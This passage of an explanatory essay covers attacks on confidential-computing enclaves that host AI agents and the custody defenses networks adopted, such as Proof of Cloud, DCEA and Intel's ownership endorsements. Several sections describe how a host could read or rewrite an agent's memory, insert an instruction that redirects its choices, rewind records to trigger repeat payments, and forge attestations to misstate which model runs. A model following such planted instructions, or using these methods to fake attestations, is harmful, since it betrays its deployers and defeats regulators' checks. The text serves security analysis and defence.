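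Suppose a unit has one active input, with weight *w* and constant *b*, and the path changes when the sum reaches 0.5 and again when it reaches 1. If the host finds that inputs of 1 and 3 cause these changes, then

*w* + *b* = 0.5 and 3*w* + *b* = 1,

so both *w* and *b* are 0.25. Spielman and colleagues recovered every weight in the first layer of an 11-input network with an average error below 1%, at about 20 queries per weight. They recovered deeper layers only in part. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights would take 140 billion queries, even if the method worked equally well on every layer.

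Park and colleagues timed single instructions in SGX enclaves and worked out the design of a neural network, such as the number and types of its layers, with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy. They did not recover the weights, and if an agent is built on a public model, that model's design is already known.

Cheaper setups are easier to attack. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a common design for hosts without confidential GPUs, in which the enclave keeps part of the work and an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations. The developers disguise the weights they give to the GPU. *Game of Arrows* (2025) found that with many disguises, the direction of a row of weights still identifies it, and used this to recover private weights of language models.

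None of these experiments extracted a complete large language model from an intact enclave on a confidential GPU. A host that wanted a complete model would do better to forge an attestation so that the owner would send the model to it.

### Reading and rewriting what an agent remembers

When an agent runs a public model, most of its private data is text, including its instructions, conversations and notes. Much of this may belong to people who never chose the host, such as the clinic's patients. Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts with software alone, and *CipherSteal* analysed repeated ciphertexts to reconstruct the data that people give a neural network. A host that uses DDRop on a TDX machine can copy the memory directly in plain text.

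A host who can also write to the memory can hijack the agent. The Mior researchers both read and changed a protected machine's memory. The host of the tariff agent might add one sentence to its instructions, telling it to prefer an energy company that pays the host a commission. The agent's attestation would remain valid. Hijacking could pay better than theft, since the commission arrives every month and there is no empty wallet to alert the owner.

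A host can interfere more subtly by using DDRop to rewind memory. If an agent records that it has paid an invoice and the host drops that write, the agent may pay again. The host can also erase an agent's note that a supplier's new bank details look false.

### When theft pays

Some hosts would never steal from a customer. A host who treats theft purely as a business decision would go ahead when

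*p* × *V* > *C* + *D* + *I*,

where *p* is the probability of success, *V* the value the thief can take, *C* the cost of the equipment, *D* the deposit the host would lose and *I* the future income from honest hosting.

Suppose the equipment costs $1,000, the deposit is $5,000 and the host expects to earn another $24,000 from the machine. With an even chance of success, theft is profitable on average once the agent holds more than $60,000. Spore.fun's original agent had about $114,000 in its wallet in May 2025.

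The formula is too optimistic, because a host loses the deposit and the income only if somebody discovers the theft. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected cost falls to $3,900 and theft is profitable when *V* exceeds $7,800. The same equipment works on every agent the host runs, so *V* is the total for all of them, and fifty agents with $500 each are a more attractive target than one with $10,000.

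Some networks also confiscate part of a misbehaving host's deposit, which *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls slashing. On the same assumptions, a host running a wallet with $1 million would need to deposit almost $5 million to make theft unprofitable, which few hosts could afford. Limiting how much money any one machine controls would help more. The essay's author was once asked whether a decentralized network of enclaves could be trusted with a billion dollars, and said no, but thought that it could become possible.

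### Splitting the wallet key

Dividing the key among hosts limits what a single host can steal. Suppose instead that ten hosts each hold the whole key, and each has a 5% chance of stealing it, independently of the others. The formula used for Secret Network's validators then gives a 40% chance that at least one does.

Now suppose that each host holds a share and any six can sign a payment together. A theft needs at least six dishonest hosts, and the probability of that is

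Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 10,

which comes to about 3 in a million. C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* hosts out of ten. The hosts have to produce the signature jointly, without ever assembling the key, or the machine that assembles it becomes the new weak point.

The price is some reliability. Any five hosts can now block the agent's payments by refusing to sign or going offline.

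The figure of 3 in a million is correct only if the hosts are independent, and they may not be. On a permissionless network, one person can register six machines under six names, which raises the probability of theft to 5%. All ten hosts may also use the same processor with the same undisclosed flaw. If there is a 1% chance that such a flaw exposes every share, the probability of theft is at least 1%, more than 3,000 times the calculated figure.

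A government may have power over all the hosts in its territory. The Ritual employee's essay suggests that a government could also compel a chipmaker to hand over the keys of particular processors, though the author calls this speculative.

Splitting the key also doesn't hide a running model. Ten machines can share the small calculation that produces a signature, but running a language model requires its weights and the prompt together. Multi-party computation could keep both hidden from every host, but it is far too slow. In practice, one host's machine runs the model and requests signatures for its payments from the others.

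A host who hijacks that model can therefore send the other nine a payment request that looks genuine. If they check only that the request came from the agent, they will sign it. They need their own rules, such as a daily limit or a list of approved recipients, and each must keep its own record of what the agent has spent.

### Who gains from a break

An honest host who receives a complaint about the phishing agent could use DDRop to read the agent's instructions. But the host would have had to fit the interposer before there was anything to suspect. Reading a customer's memory might also be illegal, even if the customer was a criminal. A host who reported the crime would have to explain how they got the evidence, and other customers would probably leave.

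A host that steals from a criminal agent has none of these difficulties, and a fraudster is unlikely to report a stolen wallet to the police. The theft might stop the fraud if the agent could no longer pay for its server. But the host would also have the pensioners' passwords, and could use or sell them.

Investigators may gain the most from breaking an enclave. A seized TDX machine can still sign attestations after the police unplug it and switch it back on. Investigators could use TEE.fail to extract its certification key and forge a report that names the approved program. If dstack's key service accepted the report, it would presumably send them the key to the agent's disk. The disk might contain the list of victims and perhaps the key to the wallet. With the list, the police might be able to warn the victims in time.

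Restricting the application to particular machines would not stop this, because the seized machine would be on the list. The contract's owner could stop it by removing the machine or the program from the list first. No source describes such an investigation, and a court might object to evidence obtained with a forged attestation.

People who use enclaves to prove what an AI system runs can only lose when a host breaks one. Allen and colleagues note that organizations sometimes claim to run one program while outsiders suspect another, and an attestation is supposed to show which one is running. A company might use one to show a regulator that its deployed model is the one that passed a safety test. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 also connects enclaves with securing model weights under possible export rules.

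In these cases the company often owns the machine and has a reason to deceive the regulator, like a dishonest host. With a key extracted by TEE.fail, it could present an attestation for the tested model while running a different one. The weakness that lets a host look inside a private agent therefore also makes it harder to check an AI company's claims about which model it runs.

### Would a host report a crime?

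Breakable enclaves may restore little oversight. The hosts who can look inside are mainly those who bought the equipment or learned the attack, and most of them probably plan to profit from it.

Even a fairly honest group of hosts would produce few reports, because harmful agents are too rare for random inspection to find many of them. Suppose again that ten of 10,000 agents send phishing mail, and that the agents are spread evenly over the hosts. Suppose also that 2% of hosts can break their enclaves, and that one in ten of these would report a crime while the others would steal. The thieves could then steal from about 180 agents, nearly all of them lawful. The hosts willing to report would run about 20 agents, with only a 2% chance that any of them sends phishing mail. If half of the hosts able to break their enclaves would report crimes, the thieves could still steal from 100 agents, and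 the expected number of phishing agents reported would be 0.1.

A reward for reports might lead some thieves to become informers. It would also give hosts a reason to read lawful customers' files in the hope of finding something to report, or to plant evidence. To plant evidence, a host who can rewrite an agent's memory can insert instructions to defraud pensioners, and one who has the agent's private key can sign messages in its name.

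Investigators would therefore have to compare a host's report with records that the host could not alter, such as the mail-delivery company's logs and the public ledger. Without such records, a court could not tell whether the deployer or the host had written the instructions.

Careful criminals can also avoid hosts who look inside. A fraudster who has read about TEE.fail can rent from a guarded data center, where fitting an interposer is hard, or buy a server and run it alone. Lawful customers who choose the cheapest machine on an open network are more likely to get a host who looks.

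## Proof of Cloud and ownership endorsements: admitting only known machines

After the physical attacks of 2025, networks began to control whose machines could join. They had lacked a statement of who physically controls the hardware and whether that party protects it from tampering. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, which a Ritual employee posted on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch in June 2026, calls this a *custody endorsement*. Customers could argue that a valid attestation covered custody too until 2025, when WireTap and TEE.fail showed cheap ways to imitate a genuine machine.

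### How open networks closed

According to the essay, no network that published a response still admits hosts on a valid attestation alone. The networks that researchers had attacked directly moved to other hardware or added lists of approved machines. Block builders such as BuilderNet already restricted access to approved internet addresses. The WireTap researchers had advised networks not to let arbitrary parties become trusted nodes.

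Networks that published nothing may still be open to forged attestations. Many projects, including ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, check attestations through Automata's smart contracts, which run on 11 blockchains. On a test network, these contracts accepted a TEE.fail forgery. Some of the projects add their own checks, but according to the essay, any project that relies on Automata's check alone would also accept a forgery.

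Marlin Oyster and Secret Network remain partly open, because a newcomer who rents from Amazon for Oyster, or from Azure for Secret Network, needs only the cloud company's approval.

### Proof of Cloud: members vouch for a server

Rezabek and colleagues suggested in June 2025, before the attacks, that an independent party could certify where a machine is. Proof of Cloud, an alliance that lists Secret Network and Phala among its members, tries to do this. It describes itself as vendor-neutral and says it keeps a signed registry of server hardware in data centers.

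A server gets onto the list and proves its status as follows:

1. Several members check the server together. zkVerify (2025) describes the first such ceremony, held at the Ethereum conference Devconnect, which covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. The participants sent the machines random challenges, verified their TDX attestations live, compared hashes of the results and exchanged files for a later audit.
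2. The alliance records an identifier that comes from the server's processor. On Intel machines this is the PPID, which appears in the certificate behind every attestation.
3. When a customer wants to check a machine, they send its attestation to the alliance's server software. Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* explains that the software verifies the attestation, extracts the identifier and looks it up in a list of approved machines and a list of revoked ones. A machine on both lists counts as revoked.
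4. If the machine passes, the customer receives a signed token with the machine's identity, the time and the program's measurements. The software also has a mode in which several parties sign the token jointly.

As with Secret Network's list, a forgery made with a key from an unlisted machine fails at step 3.

How much the check shows about the building depends on what the witnesses did. iExec's page *Proof of Cloud* describes physical inspections to confirm that machines are in professional data centers with biometric locks and armed guards. The steps zkVerify lists could all be done over the internet. According to a complaint among dstack's users, a server in somebody's garage was on the approved list, which surprised its owner. The complaint relays a remark from a Phala video and does not identify the machine, so it is weak evidence. But nothing in the token would let a customer rule out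 that an approved machine is in a garage.

Members also have an interest in approving machines, since Phala and Secret Network depend on those machines. An open registry would let outsiders check the members' work. Phala has told customers that anyone can confirm the location and certification of every server, but according to the essay, the public registry could not yet be searched in June 2026. Its author also doubts that checking processors one at a time with human witnesses can scale.

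An inspection also cannot reveal what happened to a processor before the inspection. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that an attacker could extract the key from a second-hand processor months or years before a data center installs it. The attacker could then forge attestations that carry the identifier of a machine on the approved list.

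### Data Center Execution Assurance: a second chip as witness

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) replaces the human witnesses with a chip. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), which records hashes of the software the server loads at start-up and signs them on request. A cloud company can certify the TPMs in its own buildings. DCEA ties the processor's attestation to a certified TPM, so a deployer gets evidence from both Intel and the data center.

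Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* sets out the steps for a customer who rents a whole physical server:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the firmware, the operating system and the other software beneath the confidential virtual machine. It stores the results in the TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key and locks it to those results. If somebody starts the server with altered software, the TPM refuses to use the key.
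3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key into its own attestation.
4. The deployer sends a fresh random number and gets back two signed reports, one from Intel's signing enclave and one from the TPM. The deployer checks that both contain the number, that the attestation names the key that signed the TPM's report, and that the two reports agree on the measurements they share. The certificates must lead back to Intel and to the cloud company.

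The method is meant to stop a host who runs the virtual machine in a basement and forwards questions for the TPM to a server rented from Google. According to Flashbots, the basement machine's attestation would name a different key from the one locked inside Google's server. Forwarding also takes time, so a deployer who sets a deadline for the answers may notice a long delay.

DCEA assumes that the processor's signature is genuine. A host with a stolen attestation key could write any TPM's key into a false attestation. The host would still need a real cloud server with approved software to sign the random number, but anyone can rent a server. A careful deployer would presumably also check that the processor's identifier belongs to the same data center.

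DCEA's main advantage over an approved list is that it checks the host's software. A hypervisor altered to track memory pages, as in the experiment that recovered prompts from TDX machines, would produce different measurements at start-up. However, an intruder who took over an approved hypervisor after start-up might not change those measurements.

*Proof of Cloud*, the paper that develops the method, reports a working prototype on Google's physical TDX servers. Wider use depends on cloud companies giving customers access to the TPM, and many do not. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers that record software loaded after launch. Arm's design has them, but according to the paper, no known Arm chip on the market implements that design. The Proof of Cloud alliance has adopted DCEA as the second of its three levels of verification, between human witnesses and continuous monitoring. In June 2026 only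 the first level was in operation. Phala explains that dstack on Google Cloud already checks a TDX attestation together with a TPM that Google manages in software. This is close to a simpler version of DCEA for ordinary cloud customers.

### Platform Ownership Endorsement: the owner signs

Intel still excludes physical attacks from what its enclaves must withstand, but Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* now presents Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) as a way to reduce the risk of them. It works like this:

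1. A data center records the permanent identifier of every processor it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it generates a second identifier, the *platform instance identity*. Intel signs a manifest that shows which processors belong to it.
3. The data center signs a statement that the platform with this identity belongs to a named owner between two dates.
4. Every attestation from the server carries the same identity. The deployer looks for a signed statement that matches it and decides whether to trust the signer.

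*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies the format. All three authors work at Intel, but Intel does not sign the endorsements. The owner, a cloud company or a firm that manages servers for others may sign them, and each customer has to choose which signers to accept. This would let OVH or a small data center in another country vouch for its machines on the same terms as Google.

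The endorsement contains only one fact about the machine's custody, the owner's name. It has no field for the machine's location or physical security. A hobbyist could truthfully endorse a server in a spare bedroom, so a network that admits only machines in guarded buildings would have to know which owners keep their machines in such buildings.

The format also has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Bronk and colleagues advise signers to keep endorsements short-lived, but Intel's tool sets a lifetime of five years by default. Flashbots warns that a server stolen from the building keeps its identity after a restart and can pass as a cloud machine until the endorsement expires or the company acts. A dishonest data center could also hand endorsed machines to an accomplice.

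A factory reset gives the server a new identity, so endorsements of the old one no longer match. This partly addresses Elod's worry about second-hand processors. If a data center resets each server before endorsing it, a thief's attestations would be for an identity that nobody has endorsed.

POE does not cover the hypervisor, so an endorsed machine could still run one built to attack the machine's customers. This matters when a node operator rents a whole server from a data center. The operator never touches the hardware but controls the software beneath the confidential virtual machine, so it could try the software attacks while the data center's endorsement remained true.

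The specification was still a draft in July 2026. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first release of the endorsement tool, which so far only extracts the identifiers. Intel also plans to put endorsements inside the attestation. The essay argues that this plan discourages early adoption, because a data center that built a system for separate endorsements now would soon have to replace it. Nobody has announced an equivalent for AMD.

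### What the large clouds offer

Google was first with a simpler system, a public registry of its TDX hosts, which it documents in *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. A deployer takes the PPID from an attestation and requests the matching file. If the file exists, the machine is one of Google's, and the file gives the machine's zone and the date Google last renewed its certificates. Flashbots has added this check to its software but would prefer POE because any hosting company could use it.

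Before this, a customer had no such proof. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and according to the essay, anyone could run it in a basement and get attestations that looked the same as Google's.

The table gives the essay's comparison of providers from June 2026, with Google's registry added.

| Provider | Protection | Who vouches for custody | Can a smart contract check that directly? | Suited to POE? |
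|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro | Isolation by Amazon's hypervisor | Amazon, within the attestation | Yes | Not applicable |
| Microsoft Azure | TDX or SEV-SNP, with a Microsoft layer inside | Microsoft | No, only through another enclave | With difficulty |
| Google Cloud | TDX or SEV-SNP | Nobody in June; Google's registry now covers TDX | Not in June | Yes |
| OVH, OpenMetal | TDX or SEV-SNP on whole servers | Nobody | No | Yes |
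| Phala Cloud | TDX | Proof of Cloud's witnesses | No | Yes, but it is pursuing Proof of Cloud |

The column on smart contracts matters to networks that admit machines automatically. A contract can verify Amazon's signature, but this takes about 63 million gas (Ethereum's unit of computing work), compared with 4 to 5 million for an Intel attestation. A contract cannot fetch Google's registry by itself, because the registry is a set of files on a web server.

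As of late 2026, a deployer can rely on Google's registry, Amazon's and Microsoft's signatures, or Proof of Cloud's witnesses. DCEA is still a prototype, and POE is a draft with an unfinished tool.

### Is this just trusting the big clouds?

One reader of the essay objected that its first half explains why enclaves cannot protect valuable secrets, especially from a government with power over the cloud company, while its second half recommends a few cloud companies. The reader asked whether the real advice was to give up on enclaves and trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

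The author replied that the first half makes a narrower claim, that today's enclaves fail when the attacker has the physical machine. A cloud company's endorsement addresses that problem by showing that the machine is in the company's building. The author accepted that this concentrates power in a few firms, and pointed to POE and Proof of Cloud as ways to spread it. The author concedes in the essay that an endorsement does not help with governments.

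The reply is convincing about thieves, but the reader has a point about the companies themselves. The essay describes a way into Google's confidential virtual machines that needs no interposer. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the customer's operating system runs, and the programs can read and change protected memory. The security firm Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server. Google publishes no signed reference values for its tables, so a customer cannot tell an ordinary table from one with a back door. An endorsement confirms that Google holds the machine, but the customer still has to trust Google not to add a back door.

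Another reader questioned whether approval by existing members always makes a network less decentralized. Without a filter, one person can register hundreds of machines under different names, and a fair admission process might produce a more varied group of hosts. This is a reasonable defense of Proof of Cloud, provided outsiders can see how the members decide.

### What a named host can do about a harmful agent

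Suppose the agent posing as a bank runs on Phala Cloud, on an approved server at OVH. If the police obtain the agent's attestation or its internet address, they can find out which company hosts the server. They can then order OVH to unplug it or Phala to suspend the customer. On a network of anonymous hosts, the police might find nobody to give such an order to.

OVH and Phala would know no more about the agent than an anonymous host would, and would still depend on outside complaints. Admission control therefore hardly helps until someone has recognized that an agent is harmful.

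The order might also harm other customers, because Proof of Cloud's revocation list identifies machines, not programs. If a fraudster shares the server with 29 other customers, revoking it would affect all of them, and a fraudster with a backup could start again on another approved machine. Suspending the one customer is more precise, but only Phala can do it.

Theft is harder in a guarded building, and a known company has far more to lose than an anonymous host with a $5,000 deposit. Lawful agents benefit most, since they have money and private data that a dishonest host would want. Criminal agents get the same protection, and when admission control removes the thieves, it also removes most of the few hosts who might have reported those agents.

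It also lets the data center influence the investigation described earlier, in which police use a seized machine's key to obtain the agent's disk key. If the key service accepts only listed machines, police would need the server to stay on the list after they seized it.

A government that wants to silence an exiled newspaper can send its order to the same registered company. Having hosts in several countries would preserve some resistance to censorship, but a fraudster could also look for a host in a country that ignores foreign police.

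### Who checks the customers?

None of the three repairs vets the deployer, so a fraudster who rents an approved machine passes every check that a clinic would. The Proof of Cloud token identifies the machine and reports the program's measurements, but the project's documentation warns that this is not an authorization decision. DCEA and POE cover the hardware and its owner, and DCEA also covers the host's software.

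Google's system comes closest to identifying a customer. Besides the registry, it writes a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number into each TDX attestation, to stop one customer from presenting another's attestation. The project number belongs to an account, and Google has records of who opened and paid for it. With a court order, police could trace a harmful agent's attestation to those records. An outsider would learn only the number, and the account might have been opened with a stolen identity.

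Tracing a machine to its user can fail when one company resells another's machines. OVH knows that Phala rents a server, but not necessarily who rents a virtual machine from Phala. If that customer paid in cryptocurrency, tracing the virtual machine from the named host leads to an unnamed wallet.

A network could also check its customers. For example, its key service could release secrets only to deployers who have shown identification to a trusted company. This would help the police find the owner of a reported agent, but it would also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. An agent that rents its own server has no identification to show, so the network would have to accept a responsible person in its place or refuse it.

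### Hardware that needs no guard

The long-term alternative is a chip that withstands its owner. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to build enclaves from open designs, so that customers need not trust Intel, AMD or a cloud company. The essay describes three lines of work:

- A signing chip from the Belgian university UCLouvain and the group SIMPLE-Crypto would use a *physical unclonable function*. Every chip has tiny, random differences from manufacturing. The signer would measure its own differences and compute its key from them each time, so that no stored key exists to steal. Probing the chip tends to disturb the differences and destroy the key.
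- Open chip designs, combined with a method called IRIS for inspecting finished chips without destroying them, would let outsiders look for hidden changes made in the factory.
- A complete new enclave, led by the company Fabric Cryptography, would put these ideas into a processor that can run ordinary programs.

The signing chip is a four-year program, and the new enclave still needs a feasibility study. After a reader objected, the author softened the essay's suggestion that extracting a key would be physically impossible. The goal is to make extraction impractical under stated assumptions.

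The signing chip should prevent forged attestations, but it would not protect an AI agent's prompts and passwords, which would still travel to ordinary memory, where an interposer could record them. Only the complete enclave could protect those, and it would need a way to encrypt and check very large memories, a problem Intel and AMD have not solved.

Flashbots contrasts this approach with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, in which Apple controls the hardware from manufacture to daily operation. Apple can build such a system sooner, but outsiders cannot independently verify all of it, and unknown hosts cannot join.

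If the open hardware works, networks could drop their lists of known machines and admit anyone again. A person with a server at home could process a clinic's records without being able to read or sell them, and no cloud company could refuse the clinic service. The same person could run the phishing agent without knowing it. The police would have no registered company to contact, and if they found the server, they could no longer use the TEE.fail or DDRop attacks to see what it was running.
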